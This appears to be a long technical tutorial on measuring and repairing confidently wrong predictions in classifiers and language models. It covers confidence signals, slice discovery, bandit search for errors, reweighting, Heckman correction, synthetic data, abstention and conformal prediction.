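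To show that the error rate in a slice is below 1%, testers need about 300 cases from the slice with no errors. If the slice makes up 2% of all cases, a random sample needs about 15,000 cases to include 300 from the slice. Searching for cases from the slice takes far less work, provided that testers choose at random among the ones they find.

More test cases are needed if errors turn up. With one error the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n, so one error in 300 cases raises the bound to 1.6%. The reference answers also have to be very accurate. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about three errors in 300 cases.

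Finding a bad slice takes far fewer labels than proving that a slice is good. In the invented case, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 examples from the slice, and the model gets about 12 of them wrong. The 95% interval for that error rate is about 36% to 81%, far above the expected 5%. But those 12 errors are mixed in with about 39 ordinary ones, and the testers will see the pattern only if they know which property to look for.

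### Reading a language model's confidence

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, but testers can read a language model's confidence in several ways:

- *Token probability* is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, multiplied together or averaged.
- *Stated confidence* is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when testers show it its own answer and ask whether it is true.
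- *Agreement* is the share of repeated responses to a question that give the most common answer.
- *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the repeated responses differ in meaning.

Token probability depends on wording. If a model asked about a refund period gives "14 days" a probability of 45% and "two weeks" 45%, it is 90% sure of the period, but neither answer has a probability above half. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping responses that imply each other. If p is a group's share of the responses, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Ten responses that split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0.

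Stated confidence can be used with any model, but its quality varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

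A model can be much worse at judging its chances on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours the ones it overestimates, which probably explains part of the gap. The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved, so its confidence was more useful for ranking problems than for predicting how many it would solve.

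Testers with access to a model's internal activations can train a separate classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Microscope* for six small models on trivia questions. For Llama 2 13B, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 59.1% of the time. Predictions based on the model's stated confidence were right 59.9% of the time, and the classifier's were right 77.9% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, however, stated confidence did slightly better than the classifier, at 78.9% compared with 78.2%. The classifier also needs labelled training questions, which can have the same gaps as any other training set.

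No signal is clearly the best at predicting correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level, four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample was too small to show that the signals differ.

### Errors the model repeats every time

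Agreement and semantic entropy measure only whether a model's responses differ. If a model gives the same answer in all 15 responses to a question, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so no threshold can separate the two cases. As with majority votes, taking more samples doesn't help. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, note the same limit on methods that look for inconsistency.

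Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's response generated without randomness, sampled 15 more with randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. They then tested each signal on self-consistent errors and other errors separately. The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions (0.5 is no better than chance).

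| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the responses did not vary. It scores below 0.5 because some right answers vary and so look less certain than the errors. The fall in the other signals is more informative, because the selection rule did not require it. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much less common as size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

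Ding found that models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly to hard questions. Participants in a graduate course had sampled 50 responses per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 59% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 28% of them. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and some reference answers may be wrong. When Ding reran part of the comparison with known versions, GPT-4.1's responses again agreed more often than the smaller model's but were no more accurate.

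A model's samples can also agree on a multiple-choice question because the model favors certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although part of that drop could be chance with so few questions. Testers should therefore shuffle the options between samples and count agreement on the answer's content rather than its letter.

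Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, so nothing else about the model differed. On five benchmarks, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Counting only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, the probability was still higher with reasoning on in all nine cases.

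Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the responses were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, so users see fewer errors. But resampling is less likely to expose the ones that remain. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher token probability for the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. A developer who turns reasoning on or off has to test the confidence signal again.

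Low agreement among responses is still a useful warning, and measuring agreement can save computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the responses agree needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate. But high agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, and finding repeated errors requires evidence from outside the model.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

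Unknown unknowns are cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence, so they are hard to find by sampling cases where the model is unsure. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to look for them. In their system, Beat the Machine, workers on a crowdsourcing site try to submit web pages that a classifier will get wrong. The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right.

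In the initial design, workers waited minutes or hours for people to check their submissions, so they could not tell whether their approach was working. Attenberg and colleagues then showed the classifier's output immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it passed as harmless. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final design has four steps:

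1. Give workers one kind of error to look for, such as hateful pages that the classifier passes as harmless.
2. Show the classifier's output as soon as a worker enters a page, and reject pages that are plainly not the kind requested.
3. Have trusted reviewers decide what the page really contains.
4. Pay a token amount for each submission, and a bonus that grows with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents.

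For comparison, reviewers checked pages drawn equally from each level of classifier confidence. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of these pages and 27% of the workers' submissions. For adult content, it was wrong on 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the comparison sample were near misses.

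These percentages are not error rates for the web, because workers chose the pages. Workers also find only the errors they can imagine and locate. Hate speech in a language that no worker reads would stay hidden, and so would a failure caused by features that people don't notice. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. Its method first learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then builds each challenge around one of them. For the cat-and-dog classifier, if the rule were "white animals are cats", a worker would be asked to look for a white dog.

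### Searching groups of similar cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of what to check, and people only supplied labels. The search that found the white chihuahuas has two stages and works without the training data or access to the model's internals.

The program starts with the unlabelled cases that the model gives a chosen label with confidence above a threshold. It divides them into groups that share simple features and have similar confidence, favouring groups with short descriptions. If the model gets one case in a group wrong, it has probably got the others wrong too.

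Choosing which group to check next is a bandit problem, so the program has to balance returning to the best group so far against trying the others. The program labels one case from each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of labels so far and n is the number from that group. The payoff is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus an allowance for the cost of labelling. Ignoring that cost, suppose group A has produced 4 errors in 10 labels and group B none in 2. Group A's value is 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and group B's is 1.58, so the program tries group B again. If the model is also right on the next three cases from B, A's value becomes 1.14 and B's becomes 1.04, so the program goes back to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also reduce the weight of a group's early results as its unlabelled cases run out.

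They tested the method on film reviews, product reviews, film-related sentences and the animal photographs, with enough labels to check 20% of the confident cases. Errors were more concentrated in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with entropy 32% to 37% lower. On the photographs, the full method did better than checking cases at random, checking the least confident cases, or checking the pictures least similar to the training set.

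The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If errors are scattered, or depend on something the features leave out, the method does no better than picking cases at random. It also finds only errors present in the pool of unlabelled cases. Labelling 20% of cases is a lot of work for a large system, since a million confident predictions would need 200,000 labels.

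### Hidden stratification and slice discovery

In medical imaging, hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of case on which a model performs very differently, but nobody has recorded which kind each case is. In a hypothetical test set of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 show a drain that doctors have already inserted, and the model has learned to recognise the drain. It detects the collapsed lung in 76 of those 80 X-rays and in 10 of the 20 without a drain. The reported sensitivity is 86%, but it is 50% for the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

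The simplest remedy is to have a specialist list the important kinds of case in advance and relabel the test set with them. Here that means looking at 100 images. But specialists can recognise only the kinds they think of, and some differences are not visible in the image.

Slice discovery tries to find such groups automatically. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early methods often searched recorded categories, such as age or hospital, and could find a slice only if someone had recorded the right category. Later methods group cases by their embeddings. Domino, as *CASPER* (2026) describes it, works on natural images, medical images and time series in three steps:

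1. Convert each case into an embedding in a space shared by images and text.
2. Fit a mixture model that groups cases with similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. Compare each group with a list of candidate phrases and use the closest ones as its description.

The groups can be hard to interpret. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that clusters of embeddings often lack coherence because an embedding mixes many properties. It also reports that newer methods first tag each case with relevant attributes and then form slices from the tags. People or multimodal language models supply the tags. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead uses a classifier that first predicts concepts from a named list and then derives the label from them. This lets the method identify the concepts that contribute most to errors, cluster the errors by those concepts and use them to explain each cluster. It can describe a slice only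 with concepts on the list.

Language models can also propose where a system might fail. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines a language model's general knowledge with descriptions of image regions to produce hypotheses about failures in object detection and segmentation, then tests each one statistically. For a construction-site detector, one hypothesis might be that it misses kneeling workers whose legs are behind a panel. Testing protects against plausible but false hypotheses, but it only covers failures the language model proposes, and a language model is probably better at suggesting well-known kinds of failure than new ones.

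People can help define a slice without labelling every error. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes in classifying toxic comments. An annotator judges whether selected errors belong to the slice, and the program uses those answers to choose which errors to show next. On several slices, choosing the errors whose membership was most uncertain gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. However, people had already defined these slices, so the experiment measured how quickly the program could recover a known group, not whether it could find a new one.

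A program that examines many slices will find some that look bad by chance. If a model has a 5% error rate everywhere and a program examines 1,000 slices of 50 cases each, about 12 slices will contain at least 7 errors, an apparent error rate of 14% or more. Testers should therefore confirm every discovered slice on fresh cases. Slice discovery also depends on labelled errors. If a slice makes up 0.1% of cases, a labelled set of 2,000 contains about two examples of it, too few to form a cluster. A labelled set that went through the same filter as the training data may contain none.

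### Disagreement between models

Another way to find candidates is to give the same unlabelled inputs to a second model and have people label the cases where the answers differ. This can expose an error that the first model makes every time, as long as the second model does not share it.

Published estimates of how often models share errors can differ widely because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues looked at questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. That percentage is out of all Qwen's repeated errors, including those Llama didn't make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure counts only models that were wrong, and they had only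 a few wrong options to choose from.

Chance and position bias can also make wrong answers match. Ding allowed for both when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, or 67%, compared with the 31% expected from chance and position bias. Both models were usually confident in these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A weaker model from another developer may therefore expose errors that a better but more similar one would share.

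The Colombian results illustrate why disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which questions to label than for choosing an answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions. If it was one of the 15, all of them were wrong on at most 1.6%, so another model was right on at least 83% of the questions the best model got wrong. A person who checked every disagreement would find those errors, but with 15 models they would also have to check many questions that the best model got right.

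A second model can help detect errors even without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues had another model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the second model's activations (last row of the AUROC table). For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.85 with a small Llama model and to 0.88 with Llama-3.1-70B. None of these methods can find an error that all the models share.

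### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also flag inputs that differ from its training data, even when it is confident about them. A simple detector measures the distance from each new input's embedding to that of the nearest training example. Developers choose a threshold that, say, 95% of ordinary held-out inputs fall within, and send new inputs beyond it to a person.

This works best for inputs that are clearly out of place, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It is much less reliable for inputs that resemble the training data. A network that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure about noise was still confident on photographs from unfamiliar classes. In the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues, checking the pictures farthest from the training set found confident errors less efficiently than the bandit did, even though it used training data that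 was unavailable to the bandit. A white dog looks much like the white cats in the training set, so it may not be far from them by this measure.

Distance from the training data also doesn't reveal when a filter has removed mostly one label from a region, as with the irregular records. A new positive record there is still close to the training data because many negative records remain in the region.

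False alarms add to the number of inputs people have to check. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of the ordinary inputs. People then have to check about 540 inputs to find 40 unfamiliar ones, and the model may have been right about some of those 40.

### Spending a limited labelling budget

The order below assumes an invented budget of 2,000 labels.

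1. Label 600 cases from the unfiltered sample, chosen at random. If the error rate is about 5%, this measures it to within about 1.7 points. Any kind of error that makes up at least 0.5% of all cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Calculate the ECE, the Brier score, the error rate above the confidence threshold and the risk-coverage curve from these cases only.

2. Spend 600 labels on the two known slices where an error would do the most harm, 300 for each. Check the first 50 before continuing. If 30 of them are wrong, the slice has already failed, and the other 250 labels are better spent elsewhere.

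3. Use 500 labels to search among confident answers. Start with cases where a model from another developer disagrees, unfamiliar inputs, and the rejected examples saved during the filter audit. Divide the candidates into groups of similar cases and let a bandit choose among them. If outsiders can find or write new inputs, pay them to look for confident mistakes, and count the checking of their submissions against the 500.

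4. Read the errors together and write down what they have in common. A language model can suggest descriptions, but each one must be clear enough for a person to pick out new cases without seeing the model's answers.

5. Use the last 300 labels to test six candidate slices, with 50 fresh cases chosen at random from each. If a slice really had a 5% error rate, 7 or more errors in 50 would occur only about 1% of the time. For a slice that fails, a paired counterfactual test can check whether the suspected detail causes the error.

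6. Leave the results of the search out of the overall error rate, because the search looked for errors on purpose. To estimate how much a confirmed slice matters, count how often it occurs in a random sample of inputs, which does not require knowing the right answers. A slice that makes up 2% of inputs and has a 60% error rate puts wrong answers in front of users 1.2% of the time.

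## Tracing a confident error to its cause and repairing it

A confident error can start at any stage between the raw data and the answer, and a repair aimed at the wrong stage may change nothing. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language model to answer nurses' questions from drug leaflets and other documents in its input. A nurse reports an answer, given with 97% confidence, that nurses may crush a certain tablet, although the leaflet's instruction is to swallow it whole. Nurses can safely crush many tablets, but a crushed slow-release tablet can deliver its whole dose at once.

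The developer confirms the right answer with a pharmacist, then asks the model about 50 other slow-release tablets. If its 97% confidence were justified, it would get one or two wrong. It gets 30 wrong, so the error affects slow-release tablets in general.

### Six questions in order

1. *Does the raw source contain such cases?* Search the data from before any filtering, one source at a time, and count the documents about slow-release tablets.

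2. *Did they pass the filter?* Calculate the pass-rate ratio for these documents, and compare those that forbid crushing with those that allow it. Leaflets consist largely of short lists, which a quality filter may mistake for junk.

3. *Does the model fit them in training?* Ask about the leaflets that did reach the training set. If the model gets these wrong, training gave them too little influence. If it gets them right but fails on similar new ones, it has probably memorised them.

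4. *Does it answer correctly from the evidence alone?* Give the model only the question and the sentence that answers it.

5. *Does the answer follow a changed detail?* Edit the leaflet so that it permits crushing, and change nothing else.

6. *Did confidence jump after reward training?* Put the same questions to saved versions of the model from before and after that stage. If accuracy stays at 40% while average confidence rises from 70% to 95%, reward training has turned doubtful errors into confident ones.

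| Result | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The raw source has few or no such cases | Sampling | Collect new cases |
| The source has them, but few pass, or one answer passes more often than the other | Filtering or cleaning | Restore rejected examples or reweight the rest |
| The training set has enough of them, but the model still gets them wrong | Training on an average loss | Group-robust training |
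| The model is right from the evidence alone and wrong with the full input | Competing text | Merge duplicates and mark which source applies |
| The answer stays the same when the detail changes | Memory or a shortcut | State which source takes precedence, or isolate the evidence |
| Confidence rises after reward training and accuracy does not | Rewards for correctness only | A reward that also scores confidence |

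Developers who use another company's model usually can't see its training data, so they may have to start at question 4.

Several rows can apply at once. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that workers in low poses are both harder to detect and less likely to pass the quality filter, and these losses multiply. In an invented example, a detector finds 60% of kneeling workers and 80% of the others, and the filter keeps 50% and 90% of the workers detected in each group. The overall retention rates are then 30% and 72%, a ratio of 0.42. Correcting the filter alone would raise the ratio only to 0.75.

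Two causes can also hide each other. If the hospital's model has learned a false rule about tablets and its input contains an old memo with the same mistake, either may be enough to produce the wrong answer. Fixing only one of them, by removing the memo or retraining on the missing leaflets, then changes little. The developer has to try both changes together before ruling out either cause.

### Reweighting the examples that survived

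The lender that admitted rejected applicants at random could use inverse-probability weighting because it had set the probabilities itself. The same method can repair filtered data if an audit has measured the retention rates. Each remaining example gets a weight of 1 divided by its retention rate.

In the invented set of irregular cases, the filter kept 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, which left 6 positives and 36 negatives. Each positive gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and each negative 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The weighted totals are 60 and 40, so the share of positives returns to 60%.

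That share now depends heavily on six cases. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) measures this with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 100² ÷ 644, so the 42 weighted cases are about as informative as 15 unweighted ones. If the filter had by chance kept 4 positives instead of 6, the same weights would have given a positive share of 50%, and with 8 positives, 67%. If it had kept none, the estimated share would have been 0% whatever the weights.

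Reweighting may also have little effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that reweighting influences a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades as the network comes to fit all its training data. Group DRO can fail for the same reason. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalizing large parameters in the network restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on CIFAR-10.

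When selection depends on the label and both retention rates are known, developers can instead correct the model's output, as they do after undersampling. Multiplying the learned odds of 1/6 by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 recovers the true odds of 1.5.

### What weighting assumes

In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) set out two assumptions much like those for selective labels. The first is that, among cases with the same values of the variables that cause selection, selected and unselected cases do not differ in their inputs or outcomes. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

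If the first assumption is violated, most of the bias can remain. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Such tests often keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. About 58% of these selected questions passed the test, compared with 50.7% of all questions. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps lowered the estimate to 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. No weight exceeded 3.83, so extreme weights don't explain the failure. The number of steps evidently captured only part of what made a correct answer likely.

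Weighting can also fail when the second assumption barely holds. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) studied a scenario in which one group had a 90% chance of selection and another had 1%. Even with the true selection model, the weighted estimate was off by 6.1 percentage points. Stratification, which calculates a result for each group and combines the results by population share, had an error about 750 times smaller.

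The study recommends stratification if the largest weight is more than 100 times the median, the effective sample size is less than half the actual size, or features remain unbalanced by more than 0.1 standard deviations after weighting. Developers should check all three. In the study's own scenario, the effective sample size was 93.5% of the actual size, so checking it alone would have given no warning.

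If some kinds of cases could not have been selected, developers can limit their claims to the population the data cover. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give guidance on choosing what to estimate in such situations in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*.

Liu, Wang and Altman show how to put an upper limit on a model's expected loss in a target population when developers can measure only some causes of selection there. They multiply the model's loss on each training case by two factors, then average the results to get the limit. The first factor corrects for the causes developers can measure, and the second allows for the worst case from the others. Suppose a certain combination of symptoms and outcome occurs in 2% of a hospital's patients of a given age and income, but in 5% of those who are also disabled. If nobody knows how disability varies with age and income in the wider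 population, the second factor is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A hospital can use the limit to decide against deploying a model, but the method doesn't repair the model.

### What Heckman's correction adds

Weighting can't correct for selection based on information missing from the data, such as the court judgments that some loan officers consider. In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a correction that models selection and outcome together. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) adapts it to neural networks.

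One equation predicts whether a case is selected, and another predicts a numerical outcome. Each has an error term for whatever the data omit. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's error, then for cases with given features

average outcome among selected cases = true average + ρσλ

The factor λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the chance of selection. It is about 0.11 when that chance is 95%, 0.80 when it is 50% and 2.06 when it is 5%. Howe's main simulation used ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, so recorded outcomes are on average 0.93 too high for cases with a 5% chance of selection and 0.05 too high for cases with a 95% chance. The method estimates this excess and removes it.

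The method needs an instrument to estimate the term reliably. An instrument is a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose loan applicants go at random to strict or lenient officers. If those accepted by strict officers repay more often than similar applicants accepted by lenient ones, selection must be the reason. Howe suggests looking for instruments in the site, sensor or annotator a record came from, or in randomness deliberately added to data collection.

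Howe tested 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The table shows how often they did so for inputs with at most a 30% chance of selection.

| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group of networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| The same, with exact selection weights | 43.1% | – |
| Heckman's correction, fitted in two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |

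Exact weights made things worse because they gave the most influence to cases that were unlikely to be selected, and those cases tended to have the largest unrecorded advantages. Without an instrument, the intervals from another way of fitting Heckman's model covered 84.7%, but only because they were wide. The model's predictions were still off by 0.58 on average.

The simulation favours the correction because its data came from the same equations that the correction assumes. Howe, an independent researcher, also applied artificial selection to two real datasets. In the under-sampled regions, the correction reduced calibration error from 0.201 to 0.051 for house prices and from 0.223 to 0.138 for wine ratings.

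If selection depends on something unrecorded and no instrument exists, developers need new data, such as the lender's random admissions. They also need it when the filter keeps no examples of some kind of case, or so few that the effective sample is too small to be useful.

### Restoring, collecting or generating examples

Restoring rejected examples is the easiest option if someone saved them, but loosening a filter may not help. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) took web text that had passed basic rules and kept the 10% that a quality classifier rated best. They also tried keeping 20%, and having a language model rewrite the documents before keeping the best 10% of the results. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

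| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| Best 20% | 28.2 | 36.3 |
| Rewritten text only | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| Best 10% plus rewritten text | 29.9 | 37.5 |

Adding rewritten text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0 to 44.5. About 82% of the added text came from documents that the classifier would have discarded. The middle model's gain depended on the mixture, since equal parts of original and rewritten text gave a score of only 36.4. *RePro* (2025) also got its best results by combining recycled text with original text.

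These are averages, so they don't show whether the restored text corrected errors on rare subjects. Rewriting can also introduce the rewriting model's mistakes. In the hospital's case, a model that wrongly treats every tablet as safe to crush might delete the warning from a leaflet. The developer would do better to restore the original leaflets, which are accurate despite their style.

Targeted collection works best when the developer knows a source where the missing cases are common. In the dataset of Agarwal and colleagues, 0.95% of the people from the company's own cameras were in low poses, compared with 10.52% from an outside collection of construction images. At those rates, finding 100 examples would require about 10,500 people from the company's cameras or 950 from the outside images. The two sources differ in camera position and in the work they show, and the figures describe data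 that had already passed the filter. Developers should also collect standing workers from the new source, or the detector may learn to associate that source's image style with kneeling.

Synthetic examples have produced mixed results and seem to work better as an addition to plentiful real data than as a substitute for it. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 generated images, balanced across ten groups by age and sex, to real medical images. With 40,000 real images, the worst group's score rose to 0.31, compared with 0.17 for a model trained on all the real images alone. On this scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 500 real images, adding the generated ones did harm.

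Other studies found smaller gains or none. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) reports human pose estimation scores of 0.449 with synthetic images alone, 0.746 with real images and 0.761 with both, each from a single training run. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) added ultrasound images for people aged 40 to 44, an under-represented group, and average AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.747, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on synthetic chest X-rays improved results in all eight groups by age and sex on four datasets.

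*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a heart-failure study, found that adding synthetic records for under-represented groups did not reliably improve predictions for those groups. It recommends considering simpler alternatives, such as repeating the groups' real records or giving them more weight.

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Generated images that were correct and resembled the real data tended to be easy to classify, so they added little where the model was weak. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites a warning that generated members of minority groups may be "caricatures". A generator trained on filtered data also has the same gaps as the model it is meant to repair. If its training data contain only 6 irregular positives, it can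 produce thousands of variations on those 6 but has no information about the 54 that the filter removed.

### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

While a repair is under way, a developer can have the model abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. This usually raises average accuracy, but it can make a bad slice worse. In an invented example, a model abstains on the cases it is unsure about:

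| Cases | Right and sure | Right and unsure | Wrong and sure | Wrong and unsure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 800 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 in the slice | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 40% |

Abstention raises average accuracy from 91% to 95% but lowers accuracy in the slice by 20 points. In the slice, most correct answers have low confidence and most incorrect ones have high confidence, so abstention removes a larger share of the correct answers.

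In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets they tested, but on CelebA the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

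In this analysis, an answer's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero. When a group's margins follow a bell curve, the side of zero with more answers also has the more confident ones on average. Abstaining more therefore raises the group's accuracy on the remaining answers if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

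Abstention improved accuracy in every group when the models had been trained by group DRO and already had similar accuracy across groups. Developers should therefore try to close accuracy gaps between groups before they add abstention. Even then, people in under-represented groups may have to wait for a human decision more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that models tend to be less certain about these groups.

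### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guaranteed chance that the set contains the right answer. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, describe the standard version, split conformal prediction. For a 90% guarantee, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases for calibration, separate from the training data.
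2. Give each one a score that is high when the model considers the right label unlikely, such as 1 minus that label's probability.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th. It becomes the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. A developer can accept single-label sets as answers and send the other cases to a person.

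If the new case is drawn from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee doesn't require a calibrated model, although a poor model will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over new cases and calibration samples, so coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can be far lower in one slice of the data. If coverage is 14% in a slice that makes up 5% of cases and 94% elsewhere, the average is still 0.05 × 14% + 0.95 × 94%, or 90%. Suppose a classifier gives a white dog a 5% chance of being a dog, so the label "dog" gets a score of 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 excludes that label and leaves only "cat" in the set, so the confident error remains. If the calibration set passed through the training filter, the guarantee also doesn't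 apply to the kinds of case the filter removes.

### Guarantees for each group

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this produces very large prediction sets for small groups. A group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the method has to include every label in the set.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that this weakness extends beyond one method. Suppose a group has m calibration cases and the model handles all of them well. The next case could still be the one bad case among m + 1, with a probability of up to 1 ÷ (m + 1). If that maximum is above the permitted error rate, a fixed rule that uses only the group's own cases must return the largest set. Pooling data from similar groups can avoid this limit, but only with a weaker guarantee or further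 assumptions.

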